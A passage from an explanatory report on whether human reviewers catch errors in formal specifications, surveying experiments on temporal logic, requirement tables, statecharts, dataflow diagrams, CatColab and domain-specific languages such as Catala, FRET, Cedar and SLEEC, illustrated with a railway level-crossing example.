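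Participants judged most of the valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to accept specifications an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, even though a specification is bad if it allows a single losing plan. They also found signs of a similar pattern when they reanalysed the LTL data on sequences. In two of the three rounds, participants had more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

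The participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although people tended to prefer the text. So unfamiliar symbols cannot explain most of the errors. Readers of the English version could see what each part required, but they still had to work out everything the parts together allowed.

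People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who rated their familiarity at four or five out of five were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but the difference was too small to be useful. An organisation therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

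Siu and colleagues also checked whether their colleagues had evidence for describing temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made such a claim. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors. One formula that they quote from this literature is

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

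where ∨ means "or", φ₁ is G[470,491] (z < 1.69), φ₂ is G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ is F[473,491] (y < 10.54). Every symbol has a precise meaning, and a patient reader can put the formula into words. Whether that reader could tell if it was the right rule for a given machine is a separate question, and the 25 papers did not investigate it.

### Making readers show their work

People who accept a specification after imagining one good outcome might do better if they were made to look for bad ones. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with a simpler game in which blue had 30 steps to reach a target without coming next to a red player. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

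Two groups had to support their answers by drawing paths on the grid that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid" and one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that violated the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths.

The group with feedback scored 67 per cent, the group without feedback 66 per cent and the control group 62 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Participants beat chance by 15 points, compared with 12 in the earlier study. The overall average was much higher, at 65 per cent instead of 45, but these questions had only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent instead of 33.

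The paths people drew help to explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification. People who wrongly accepted a bad specification were more likely to have drawn permitted paths than people who rightly rejected one. So some people seem to have given the right answer for a bad reason, pointing to a loss that the specification ruled out. Others drew three permitted, winning paths and concluded that all paths would win. The exercise required them to confirm a "valid" answer with examples, which is the same habit that leads people to accept bad specifications.

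Hurley and colleagues did not replicate the affirmation bias. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Their study was smaller, with 10 questions per person instead of 30, so it could have missed a moderate bias. The evidence for the bias in STL comes from one experiment, with some support from the LTL data.

One participant used a more promising strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would let it. The participant checked whether the robot would reach the target in time only after deciding that it could not be caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such failures. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, whose work involves looking for ways around rules, would do better than logicians. They did not test either idea.

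Experiments on statistical models show that testing whether people can follow a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they can find its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 people models that made identical predictions. Some people could see how the model worked, while others saw a black box. Those who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models were not logical specifications, so the result may not carry over.

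### From the experiments to a real audit

Real auditors differ from these participants, and some of the differences favour the auditors. Most participants in the STL studies were members of the public who had learned the notation that day. They spent a few minutes on each question and earned between 67 cents and two dollars for a correct answer. A safety engineer may have weeks to examine a specification, colleagues to consult and a career at risk. The results therefore don't show that professional audits miss half of all errors.

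Training helps with short exercises. The researchers in the first LTL study made fewer errors than the students, and expertise improved accuracy in Z. But even people who study these errors can make them. The appendix of the paper by Hurley and colleagues defines "until" with its two sides swapped, though this did not affect their experiment, which used only G and F.

The effect of more time is less certain, and time helps only if somebody uses it to look for errors. Doubling the time brought no significant gain in the second STL study, but participants had only minutes, so the result may not hold for a review lasting several weeks. Outside the laboratory, the errors in Cryspen's specification went unreported for eighteen months, although the text was public.

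Other differences make a real audit harder. The game specifications fitted on a screen, while a real one may run to hundreds of pages. Length had no significant effect in either STL study, but all the texts were short. In the experiment by Finney and colleagues, students scored below half marks on a specification of only 121 to 165 lines. Participants in the game also knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas an auditor often has to work out what the users want, and different users may want different things.

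Participants also saw far more bad specifications than an auditor would expect to see. Half of the specifications in the first STL study were bad, and the answer sheet reminded people of two ways they could be bad. A reviewer whose last twenty specifications were all fine has less reason to suspect the next one. This could strengthen a bias towards acceptance, but none of these experiments tested that effect by varying the share of bad specifications.

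The largest gap is that none of these studies tested domain experts on a system from their own field. Vinter and colleagues found that realistic content improved reasoning with if-then rules, from 79 to 90 per cent, but in their other experiments the abstract version was often easier. Familiar subject matter may help readers spot a false statement, but it may also lead them to rely on what they know about reactors or trains instead of what the text states.

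### What readers would probably miss at the level crossing

None of the experiments used the level crossing, so any prediction of how well readers would spot its four errors is inferred from similar tasks. The missing-requirement error resembles the specifications that let blue lose, which participants in the first STL study usually misjudged. A reader who pictures an ordinary day at the crossing will imagine the barrier going down for the train and up again afterwards, and will see nothing wrong because the specification permits this.

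Many readers would probably miss the late-barrier error for the same reason, since they picture the barrier closing in time. Translating the formula as "whenever there is a train, the barrier eventually comes down" might prompt them to ask how late it may close, but the results for English text suggest that they often would not ask.

The formula about the blinking light is the closest evidence for the no-train error. Readers thought its two conditions described a sensible pattern and missed that together they ruled out any red light. The level-crossing model is harder to check in one respect, because its two conditions may be pages apart.

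The experiments provide very little evidence about the false-timing error. Participants received all the relevant facts, so no question depended on knowing that a stated fact was out of date. An experimenter would have to recruit signalling engineers and plant the error in a model of their own railway to find out how often they would catch it.

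## Tables and diagrams as formal notations

Since the 1970s, engineers in aviation and nuclear power have written formal requirements as tables and diagrams, partly so that colleagues without training in logic can review them. A table or diagram is formal if exact rules define the meaning of every cell, box and arrow. Layout alone may not help much, since readers of signal temporal logic did about equally well with formulas, indented text and decision trees. But a table makes some omissions visible, and a program can search it for others.

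### Tables and two automatic checks

The Software Cost Reduction method, or SCR, dates from the late 1970s, when the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote down the requirements for the flight software of the A-7E attack aircraft. Around 1990, engineers used similar tables to examine the software that shuts down the reactors at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. One group wrote tables of what the software should do, another derived tables from the code, and a third compared the two sets. This verification checked the code against the requirements, so it would not have revealed a mistake that both contained.

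In its simplest form, an SCR table pairs conditions with values. Suppose an engineer writes this one for the level-crossing barrier, where "approaching" means that the sensor has reported a train that has not yet reached the crossing:

| Condition | Barrier command |
|---|---|
| A train is approaching | lower |
| No train is on the crossing | raise |

Each row sounds reasonable. To find out whether the rows work together, a program can apply two checks. The overlap check, also known as disjointness, requires that no two conditions can hold at once. The coverage check requires that at least one condition holds in every situation. For conditions c₁ to cₖ, this means that

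cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true for two different rows *i* and *j*, and

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ is always true.

Here c₁ is *approaching* and c₂ is ¬*train*, which leaves only four situations to examine:

| Train approaching | Train on the crossing | Command |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | raise |
| no | yes | none |
| yes | no | lower and raise |
| yes | yes | lower |

The table fails both checks. Its conditions overlap when a train is approaching but hasn't arrived, which is routine at a crossing. They also leave a gap, because the controller gets no command when a train is on the crossing and no other is approaching. Changing the first condition to *approaching* ∨ *train* and the second to ¬*approaching* ∧ ¬*train* removes both faults, because the second is then the negation of the first.

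Real tables cover too many situations to list, but a program can search for one that breaks either rule and show it to the engineer. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw described automatic consistency checks for SCR in 1996.

The coverage check would also help with the missing-requirement error. If an engineer wrote only the row for lowering the barrier, the program would report that the table has no command for when there is no train. The engineer could still enter "lower" for that case, which would close the road permanently, but a reviewer could then see the entry and question it. However, the check covers only the facts in the table. If nobody has thought of a car stuck under the barrier, the table can pass without a row for it.

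Both checks also depend on the world model, because a checker usually ignores situations that the model rules out. Under the no-train error, the sensor never reports a train and no train reaches the crossing, so the only situation left is the one without trains, and the faulty table above passes both checks. Neither check would reveal the late-barrier or false-timing error, because the table specifies which command to send, not how long the barrier takes to carry it out.

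### AND/OR tables

Nancy Leveson's group used a different kind of table for TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. The group's language, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), describes a system as a set of modes and the conditions for moving between them. Each condition is an *AND/OR table*. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson (2002), in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, give an example from a flight management system, the computer that helps pilots fly a planned route. Part of its rule for entering Economy mode looks like this:

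| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested speed mode is Economy | true | true | true |
| Flight phase is Preflight | true | · | · |
| Flight phase is Takeoff | · | true | · |
| Flight phase is Climb | · | · | true |

A dot means the line doesn't matter in that column. The condition holds if every entry in at least one column matches the facts, so a reader can check one column at a time without keeping track of brackets. The table takes more space than the equivalent formula, which lists the three flight phases once inside an "and". The full rule for Economy mode has six lines and eight columns.

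The same specification shows why the overlap check is useful on real requirements. One of its rules puts the aircraft in Default mode whenever the system is in the state "Lateral Only". If that happens during the climb while Economy is requested, the conditions for Default and Economy both hold. Another part of the aircraft may prevent this combination, but a reviewer would still want to know about the overlap. Each rule is easy to read, but the two are in separate tables, so a reviewer could miss the conflict. A gap would be less worrying here than in the barrier table, because the system can stay in its current mode when no condition holds.

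### Statecharts and their many meanings

David Harel introduced *statecharts* in 1987. They are diagrams in which each box is a state of the system and each arrow is a possible change of state. The label on an arrow can name an event, a condition and an action. When the event occurs and the condition holds, the system carries out the action and moves to the state at the arrow's tip. Boxes can contain other boxes, and an arrow that starts at the edge of an outer box applies in every state inside it, so one arrow can replace dozens.

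Here is part of a statechart for the crossing, without the arrows that raise the barrier again:

```
+---------- Automatic ----------+
|                               |
|   Up  ----- sensor --->  Down |----- sensor --->  Manual
|                               |
+-------------------------------+
```

Suppose the engineer intended the outer arrow as a fallback. If the sensor reports a second train while the barrier is down, the controller switches to Manual and alerts a signaller. In Manual, the barrier stays where it is until the signaller moves it.

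When the barrier is up and the sensor reports a train, both arrows apply, and the controller can follow only one. *UML Vs. Classical Vs. Rhapsody Statecharts* (Crane and Dingel, 2005) compares how three popular versions of the notation resolve such conflicts. The inner arrow takes priority in UML, the software industry's standard family of diagrams, and in the design tool Rhapsody, but the outer arrow takes priority in classical statecharts, the version closest to Harel's original.

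| Barrier when the sensor reports a train | UML and Rhapsody | Classical statecharts |
|---|---|---|
| Up | barrier comes down | Manual, with the barrier still up |
| Down | Manual | Manual |

A programmer would probably expect the inner arrow to take priority, because in object-oriented programs a specific rule overrides a general one. Crane and Dingel mention this as a likely reason that UML and Rhapsody give the inner arrow priority. Under the classical rules the outer arrow has priority, so the programmer would misread the diagram without realizing it, and the barrier would be up when the first train arrived. A syntax check wouldn't catch the mistake, since the diagram is legal in all three versions.

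Even a short list of actions can have two meanings. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 0, and an arrow carries the actions x := x + 1 and y := x × 5. UML and Rhapsody execute the actions in order, so *y* becomes 5. Classical statecharts execute them simultaneously, using the old value of *x*, so *y* stays 0. Crane and Dingel also built a small diagram that ends in a different state under each of these three versions of statecharts.

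These differences are between only three versions, and Crane and Dingel report at least 20 by 1994. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe's *Statecharts* says that four current tools, Statemate, Rhapsody, Yakindu and Stateflow, each implement a different variant. A standard does not settle every question. The UML standard gave its rules only in prose, and Fecher, Schönborn and colleagues found 29 ambiguities, inconsistencies and needless restrictions in them (*29 New Unclarities in the Semantics of UML 2.0 State Machines*). OMG, the body behind UML, has since published a separate specification, *Precise Semantics of UML State Machines*.

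An audit can go wrong if the verifier and the finished system follow different rules. A verifier that uses the UML rules can correctly prove that the barrier comes down for the first train. But if another tool generates the controller under the classical rules, the proof does not cover that controller. Reviewers can guard against this by asking which semantics each tool uses and working through at least one conflict between arrows.

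TCAS II exposed another weakness of this kind of notation. RSML, like statecharts, let one part of the system trigger changes elsewhere by broadcasting an internal event. Zimmerman and colleagues recall that these events caused most of the errors in the TCAS II specification and that reviewers disagreed about what the events meant. Leveson's group dropped them from its next language, SpecTRM-RL, which instead orders changes by listing the values each one depends on.

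### Dataflow diagrams

Control engineers more often draw *dataflow diagrams*, in which boxes calculate and wires carry values between them. Two tools for this are SCADE, common in aircraft and railway software, and Simulink, common in cars and many other machines. Each box stands for an equation, so the diagram is a system of equations that the controller solves at every tick of its clock.

At the crossing, an engineer might connect the sensor to an "or" box and feed the box's previous output back into it through a delay. If *n* counts the ticks, the diagram stands for

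lower(n) = sensor(n) ∨ (lower(n − 1) ∧ ¬clear(n))

where *clear* is true at the moment a train leaves the crossing. The controller starts lowering the barrier when the sensor reports a train, and keeps it down until the train has left.

The equation is exact, but it contains a fault that is easy to miss. If a second train passes the sensor while the first is still on the crossing, the first train's departure makes *clear* true and raises the barrier in front of the second. The wires are all where the engineer wanted them, so a reader can find the fault only by imagining two trains and following the values from tick to tick, or by running the diagram as a simulation.

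Some of a diagram's meaning is also stored outside the drawing. The delay box needs a starting value for lower(0), which Simulink keeps in a settings window. If the starting value is "false" and someone restarts the controller while a train is approaching, the barrier goes up. SCADE is based on Lustre, a mathematically defined language, so a diagram's equations follow from fixed rules. The meaning of a Simulink diagram depends more on the simulator and its settings, such as the method and step size for approximating continuous motion. An auditor who reviews a printout of the diagram does not see any of these settings.

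### Experiments on tables and diagrams

Zimmerman and colleagues tested several of these notations on 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aerospace engineering. The students answered questions about small specifications based on real aerospace systems. For some questions they had to find or explain a line, and for others they had to predict the system's behavior or change the specification. The sessions lasted from 2.75 to 4 hours.

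For complex conditions, the students used English text, logical formulas, diagrams of logic gates and AND/OR tables. Nine of the 12 found the tables most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last. But they answered most questions correctly in every notation. The clearest difference was in editing, where four students made mistakes in a formula, mainly by mismatching brackets. The study is therefore stronger evidence that readers prefer AND/OR tables than that they understand them better. Leveson helped design two of the languages that use these tables, although according to the paper, its purpose was not to promote them.

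The gap between what students preferred and what they read accurately was clearest with nested states. All 12 students agreed that a specification with nesting was easier to read than a flat one, but half of them made mistakes reading the nested version that they did not make with the flat one, and didn't notice. Seven students rated a specification with internal events as more readable than one without, but 11 of the 12 failed to edit the version with internal events correctly. An organisation that chose its notation by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick one they misread.

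The study also gives a rare hint about the effect of domain knowledge. Zimmerman and colleagues expected the aerospace students to benefit from knowing this kind of system, but those students took almost four hours, compared with about three for the computer scientists, and were about equally accurate. Familiarity with state machines seemed to matter more than familiarity with aircraft. However, when the notation showed the system's overall structure as a table, the aerospace students answered every question correctly, and the computer scientists made most of their mistakes with that notation. With six people in each group, neither result is firm, and graduate students know less about real aircraft than experienced engineers do.

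*UML-B* adds UML diagrams to B, a textual formal language based on set theory, and a program translates the result into Event-B, a newer relative of B. In a model of a telephone directory, for instance, a line connects people to numbers, and marks at its ends mean that each person must have exactly one number and each number can belong to at most one person. The program turns those marks into a formula that a prover can use, so the diagram is part of the formal specification.

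In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues gave each of 41 students one system in UML-B and another in plain B. The UML-B version had a class diagram and two small statecharts with some B text, and the plain B version had five pages of B. Students earned 0.75 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.66 with B. After adjusting for the order of the tasks, the estimated advantage of UML-B was between 0.01 and 0.16 marks per minute. The paper describes UML-B as "up to 16%" easier to understand, but the 0.16 is in marks per minute, not a percentage. The average difference was roughly 13 per cent, and the true difference could be close to zero.

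Fifteen students preferred B, ten preferred UML-B, and nine chose both. B's lead may be because the students had spent nine hours learning it and only one learning UML-B. Some complained that UML-B scattered information across several diagrams, whereas B kept it in one place.

Razali, Snook and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of UML-B*, then compared UML-B with Event-B. This time the 36 students had eight hours of teaching on B, followed by one hour each on UML-B and Event-B. They scored 0.89 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.66 with Event-B. On questions about applying the information to a new situation, they scored 0.96 and 0.71. UML-B's advantage was larger than in the first experiment, although the questions had also changed. Daniel Moody's *The "Physics" of Notations* (2009), a theory of how to design visual languages, would predict this result, because one of its principles is that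 text and graphics work better together than either does alone.

Marks per minute combine accuracy and speed, so a student who makes the same mistakes in less time gets a better score. That is sensible for programmers maintaining a system, but in a safety audit, a faster reading that misses the same error is of little use. Neither Razali's group nor Zimmerman's planted errors and asked readers to find them, so their results mainly concern parsing and prediction. Different types of diagram may also differ little in how easy they are to understand. *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015) tested 22 students on a notation based on sequences of messages and one based on states, and found no significant difference.

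### Categorical diagrams and CatColab

The Safeguarded AI programme is relying on diagrams from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Ammann notes that Petri nets, electronic circuits, string diagrams and many other notations are all diagrams in this mathematical sense, and hopes that a single foundation can support them all. In a *string diagram*, boxes stand for processes and wires for whatever passes between them. Joining an output to an input means carrying out one process after another, and placing two boxes side by side means carrying out both. People can tidy up a diagram by sliding boxes along their wires without changing the specification.

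CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, a research organisation, brings some of these ideas to people outside mathematics. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* (2026) shows how it could work with a public dataset of US airline tickets. A ticket covers a whole journey, a "market" is one direction of the journey, and a coupon is one flight. The data link each coupon to a market and to a ticket, and each market to a ticket, so the three links form a triangle. A tick inside the triangle means that it *commutes*. Whichever way a reader follows the arrows from a coupon, they arrive at the same ticket. The written form of the rule is

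MktID ; ItinID = ItinID

where the left side means "go from the coupon to its market, then to the market's ticket" and the right side means "go straight to the ticket". A type checker tests the rule against every row of the data and reports any that break it.

An airline analyst could judge this rule without knowing any category theory. A railway could use the same pattern for its crossings, where every sensor belongs to a crossing and controls a barrier, and every barrier stands at a crossing. If the triangle commutes, no sensor controls a barrier at another crossing. But the diagram relies on conventions that a newcomer may overlook. In the airline example, an arrow with two heads means that every ticket has at least one market, whereas an ordinary arrow would allow a ticket with none.

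Other diagrams in CatColab describe change over time. In a *stock-flow diagram*, boxes represent quantities such as the number of infected people, and arrows show how the quantities change. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) says that Osgood and Li, two epidemiologists who had worked on Canada's COVID models, told the mathematicians that public health modellers use stock-flow diagrams more than Petri nets. Osgood and Li then helped develop software for stock-flow diagrams. Different experts can build separate parts of a model and join them by marking which quantities the parts share.

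Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) added a view that shows how a model's parts fit together. One example uses the same predator-and-prey pattern twice, for rabbits eating grass and for foxes eating rabbits. The view shows that the same rabbits are the predator in one copy and the prey in the other. An ecologist could spot a wrong connection there more easily than in a list of equations, which the tool can also show. At the level crossing, such a view could reveal that the sensor and the train depend on each other. It would not by itself show the cause of the no-train error, which is that neither can ever act.

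As with statecharts, one diagram can have several meanings, but here the choice is explicit. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) explains that the software stores the diagram separately from its interpretation, which may be a set of differential equations or a model with random events. If one person is infected with a sufficiently contagious disease, the equations always predict an epidemic, but in the random model the outbreak sometimes dies out by chance. An epidemiologist who approves the diagram therefore still needs to know which interpretation the proof uses.

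It is an open question whether domain experts find more errors with these diagrams. In *CatColab*, Patterson (2024) announced the tool as a way to make this kind of modelling accessible to people without training in category theory. Slides for the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories* present the hypothesis that one editor can support many logics and still be comfortable to use. Neither the release notes for version 0.6 nor *Changing the frame* reports a test with readers. A useful test would include errors planted in the connections between parts, because composition hides detail much as nested states do.

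## Domain-specific languages for expert readers

A *domain-specific language* is a formal language built around the concepts of one field, and it replaces logical symbols with words that experts in the field already use. Examples include Catala for tax and benefit law, NASA's FRET for engineering requirements, Amazon's Cedar for access rules, and SLEEC for the social, legal and ethical duties of robots. Their designers hope that people who don't read formal logic can review specifications written in these languages. Few researchers have measured whether such reviewers find errors, and the most direct test, on Catala, gave a discouraging result.

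### How such a language is built

Designers start with a vocabulary, such as "train", "barrier" and "approaching". A grammar then limits which sentences people can write. In FRETish, FRET's structured English, a requirement has a component and a response, joined by "shall", and can also include a mode of operation, a condition, a probability and a timing. The designers give each construct a formal meaning, so "within 25 seconds" always stands for the same operator. Finally, a program translates each sentence into a notation that a verifier accepts.

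The expert sees only the sentence, and has to trust that "within" means what it seems to mean and that the translator is correct. The expert also has to trust the vocabulary, because FRET treats *approaching* as the name of a true-or-false value, and somebody else connects that name to a real sensor.

Designers can check the translator by proof or by testing. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko proved the core steps of their compiler correct. FRET builds a formula in advance for each of 560 combinations of mode, condition, probability and timing. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues tested these formulas on randomly generated models and compared each result with that of a separate program that interprets the combination directly. Both methods compare the translation with the designers'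 definition of a word, so neither can reveal that an engineer understands the word differently.

### Catala and the law students

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the gain untaxed. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for couples who meet certain conditions, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. Catala follows the same order. In simplified form, the limit looks like this:

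```
definition limit equals $250,000

exception definition limit
  under condition qualifying_couple
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Catala's *default logic* applies a general rule unless an exception holds. Each piece of code appears beside the paragraph of law it expresses, so a lawyer can compare them a few lines at a time. Lawyers chose the keywords, and Merigoux and colleagues expect lawyers to review the code while programmers write it. According to the description in OCaml's *package catala*, domain experts can certify the code as correct.

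Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. After an introduction to the project and Section 121, the students read the code for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire. They answered it again after 15 minutes of discussion with Catala's designers. The last question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more.

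The experimenters had replaced a ≤ in the code with a ≥. In a rule that exempts people with at least two years of residence, for instance, this mistake would exempt those who had moved in too recently. Of the seven students who said in the second round that they could certify the code, five had not spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues call this result "very encouraging" because the students had had only a two-hour introduction, and they note that French students don't know American tax law. Both points are fair, but certification is the purpose of the review, and most of the seven students who felt able to certify were wrong. The result covers only those seven, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole group. It is small-scale evidence, like the experiments with signal temporal logic, that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

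The project's reported successes came from writing Catala rather than reading it. Merigoux and colleagues coded the French family benefits, compared their program with the government's online simulator and found no differences in the cases they ran. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code instead. They noticed that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom the law exempts, and the maintainers corrected the error.

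Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who worked on Catala, had a similar experience with a tax section that she teaches every year. According to Communications of the ACM, she spent hours debating a fine point with Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, and remarked that she had thought she knew the text well. A separate project, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, reconstructed the program for French housing benefits and discussed it with the officials who write the rules. It identified three kinds of choice that programmers made without anyone noticing: imprecision, simplification and making parts of the law invisible. These accounts suggest that translating a law exposes its ambiguities, but a lawyer who receives only the finished translation may not see them.

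Some of a Catala program's meaning also depends on software that a lawyer doesn't see. A deadline one month after 31 January, for example, could be the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes problems with the ready-made date library that Catala first used. Its replacement lets programmers state which rounding rule the law requires, and a separate analysis can check whether the choice affects a result. *CUTECat* (2024) points out that a Catala program can also crash by dividing by zero, which a reader comparing the program with the statute might not think of.

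An error in Catala code can directly make people's payments wrong. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri describes domain-specific languages as complete specifications from which a tool generates the working program. A verifier therefore has no second formal text to compare with the first, so finding errors depends on the review and on test cases. France's family benefits fund and tax authority had taken part in Catala proofs of concept by March 2026, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

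### FRET at the level crossing

Suppose an engineer wants to express the requirement "when a train approaches, the barrier shall be down within 25 seconds". In FRETish it becomes

Upon approaching Barrier shall within 25 seconds satisfy down

where *approaching* has the same meaning as in the barrier table. FRET's pattern for such sentences gives the formula

G((¬approaching ∧ X approaching) → X F[0,25] down) ∧ (approaching → F[0,25] down)

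The first half applies when *approaching* is false now and true at the next step. The barrier must then be down at some step between that change and 25 steps later. The second half covers a train that is already approaching at the first step. The numbers count steps, which are the same as seconds only if each step lasts one second.

The sentence and the formula part company when a second train passes the sensor before the first has reached the crossing:

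| Seconds | Event | *approaching* | *down* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First train passes the sensor | becomes true | false |
| 20 | Second train passes the sensor | stays true | false |
| 25 | Barrier finishes closing | true | becomes true |
| 30 | First train reaches the crossing | stays true | true |
| 35 | First train leaves and the barrier rises | true | becomes false |
| 50 | Second train reaches the crossing | becomes false | false |

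The formula holds even though the second train meets an open barrier. "Upon" triggers only when its condition changes from false to true, and *approaching* has been true since the first train. Most people would read "when a train approaches" as applying to every train.

FRET also has the word "whenever", which applies the rule at every step while the condition is true, but this doesn't solve the problem. At 35 seconds the barrier is rising and the second train is still approaching, so the rule requires the barrier to be down again by 60 seconds, but the train arrives at 50. Triggering the rule separately for each train wouldn't help either. The second train's deadline would be 45 seconds, and the barrier was down at 25, which satisfies "within" because it only requires the barrier to be down at one moment, not to stay down.

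The engineer therefore needs another requirement, such as "Barrier shall always satisfy train => down", which is the crossing's original safety property. The two requirements together rule out the accident, but a reviewer who checked only the first could easily believe that it was enough.

FRETish also makes it easy to write the late-barrier error. The timing is optional, and if the engineer leaves it out, FRET assumes "eventually", so the requirement "Upon approaching Barrier shall satisfy down" allows the barrier to close an hour later. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) found that 66 of the 211 requirements in four projects either used "eventually" or left the timing out.

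One of their examples is an aircraft engine requirement that the controller "shall satisfy" the control objectives if sensors are faulty while the engine is tracking the pilot's commands. The formula is satisfied if the controller meets the objectives once, at any later time, though a pilot would surely expect it to meet them throughout the fault. If the grammar had made the timing compulsory, the reviewer would at least have seen the word "eventually".

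The fullest account of experts reading FRETish is *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a robot that helps people get dressed. The team turned 146 plain-English requirements into 117 different FRETish sentences, and an expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every sentence. The team spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying ambiguities with the robot expert. They reported that the review helped but did not measure its benefit, as they kept no systematic record of how many points came up or what changed as a result.

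Part of the benefit is that the FRETish requirements replace vague phrases with specific numbers. The original text asked for corrective action in a "timely manner", while the FRETish version specifies 30 seconds. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Because this threshold is explicit, another expert can ask whether missing one possible collision in ten is acceptable.

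The review left a loss of meaning uncorrected. One requirement was for the robot to listen for speech while it gives audio feedback, and another was for it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which requires stopping after the robot has detected speech. A robot that never listens could satisfy that sentence, because it would never detect speech. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed the problem when they compared requirements across categories, and they warn that identical FRETish sentences can come from requirements with different meanings.

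In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the Collins Aerospace engineers who supplied the aircraft engine requirements call the FRETish versions "much more clear" than the English ones and say that FRET forces people to think about what a requirement means. FRET also displays a diagram and an explanation of each sentence, and includes a simulator, which *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) presents as a way to clear up subtle points of meaning. These tools could have exposed the second-train problem if someone had thought to try two trains. Neither the engineers' praise nor the existence of the tools shows how often readers catch a wrong sentence, and indented English did no better than formulas in the tests of signal temporal logic.

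### Cedar and SLEEC

Cedar describes who may do what in a computer system. Suppose a railway lets signallers raise barriers by remote control, but not while a train is approaching:

```
permit (principal in Role::"Signaller",
        action == Action::"RaiseBarrier", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"RaiseBarrier", resource)
  when { resource.trainApproaching };
```

A security administrator can probably follow this after a short introduction. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" overrides every "permit". But if the sensor is offline and the crossing's record has no entry for *trainApproaching*, the condition produces an error and Cedar skips the "forbid" rule that contains it. Only the "permit" rule is left, so the signaller can raise the barrier even though the text appears to forbid it. If the engineer had put the condition in the "permit" rule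 instead, the same error would have blocked the request.

Cedar's validator can warn about this if the railway has declared that the entry may be missing. Amazon has also put unusual effort into checking the parts of Cedar that readers have to trust. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved properties of it and compared it with the production code on millions of random inputs. Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator and that random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. These figures count errors in Cedar's own software and don't show how often administrators misread a policy.

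SLEEC has a more varied readership. Its rules have the form "when … then … unless …", and a program translates them into a formal notation for timed processes. In 2024, Nick Feng, Lina Marsso, Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues described nine case studies in which ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers worked on rules for systems such as care robots and drones. The teams wrote 233 rules. An automatic analysis found 62 problems, including conflicts and redundant rules, and generated an explanation of each so that the team could repair it. Because a tool found the problems, the count doesn't show how many the experts would have found by reading, or how many faulty rules went undetected.

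The word "unless" in SLEEC needs particular care. Consider this rule for the crossing:

```
when TrainApproaching then LowerBarrier within 25 seconds
  unless personOnCrossing then SoundAlarm within 1 seconds
```

If someone is on the crossing, the alarm replaces the duty to lower the barrier. A reader could easily think that the alarm is an extra precaution and the barrier still has to come down.

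### Comparisons with general-purpose languages

In 2012, Tomaž Kosar, Marjan Mernik and Jeffrey Carver published the best-known experiments on whether domain-specific languages are easier to understand. Programmers answered questions about programs in three fields: diagrams of a product's optional features, drawings of graphs, and the layout of windows on a screen. Each participant used both a domain-specific language and a general-purpose language, such as Java or C#, with a library for the same field. The questions covered learning the notation, understanding a program and changing it. Participants were more accurate and more efficient with the domain-specific languages.

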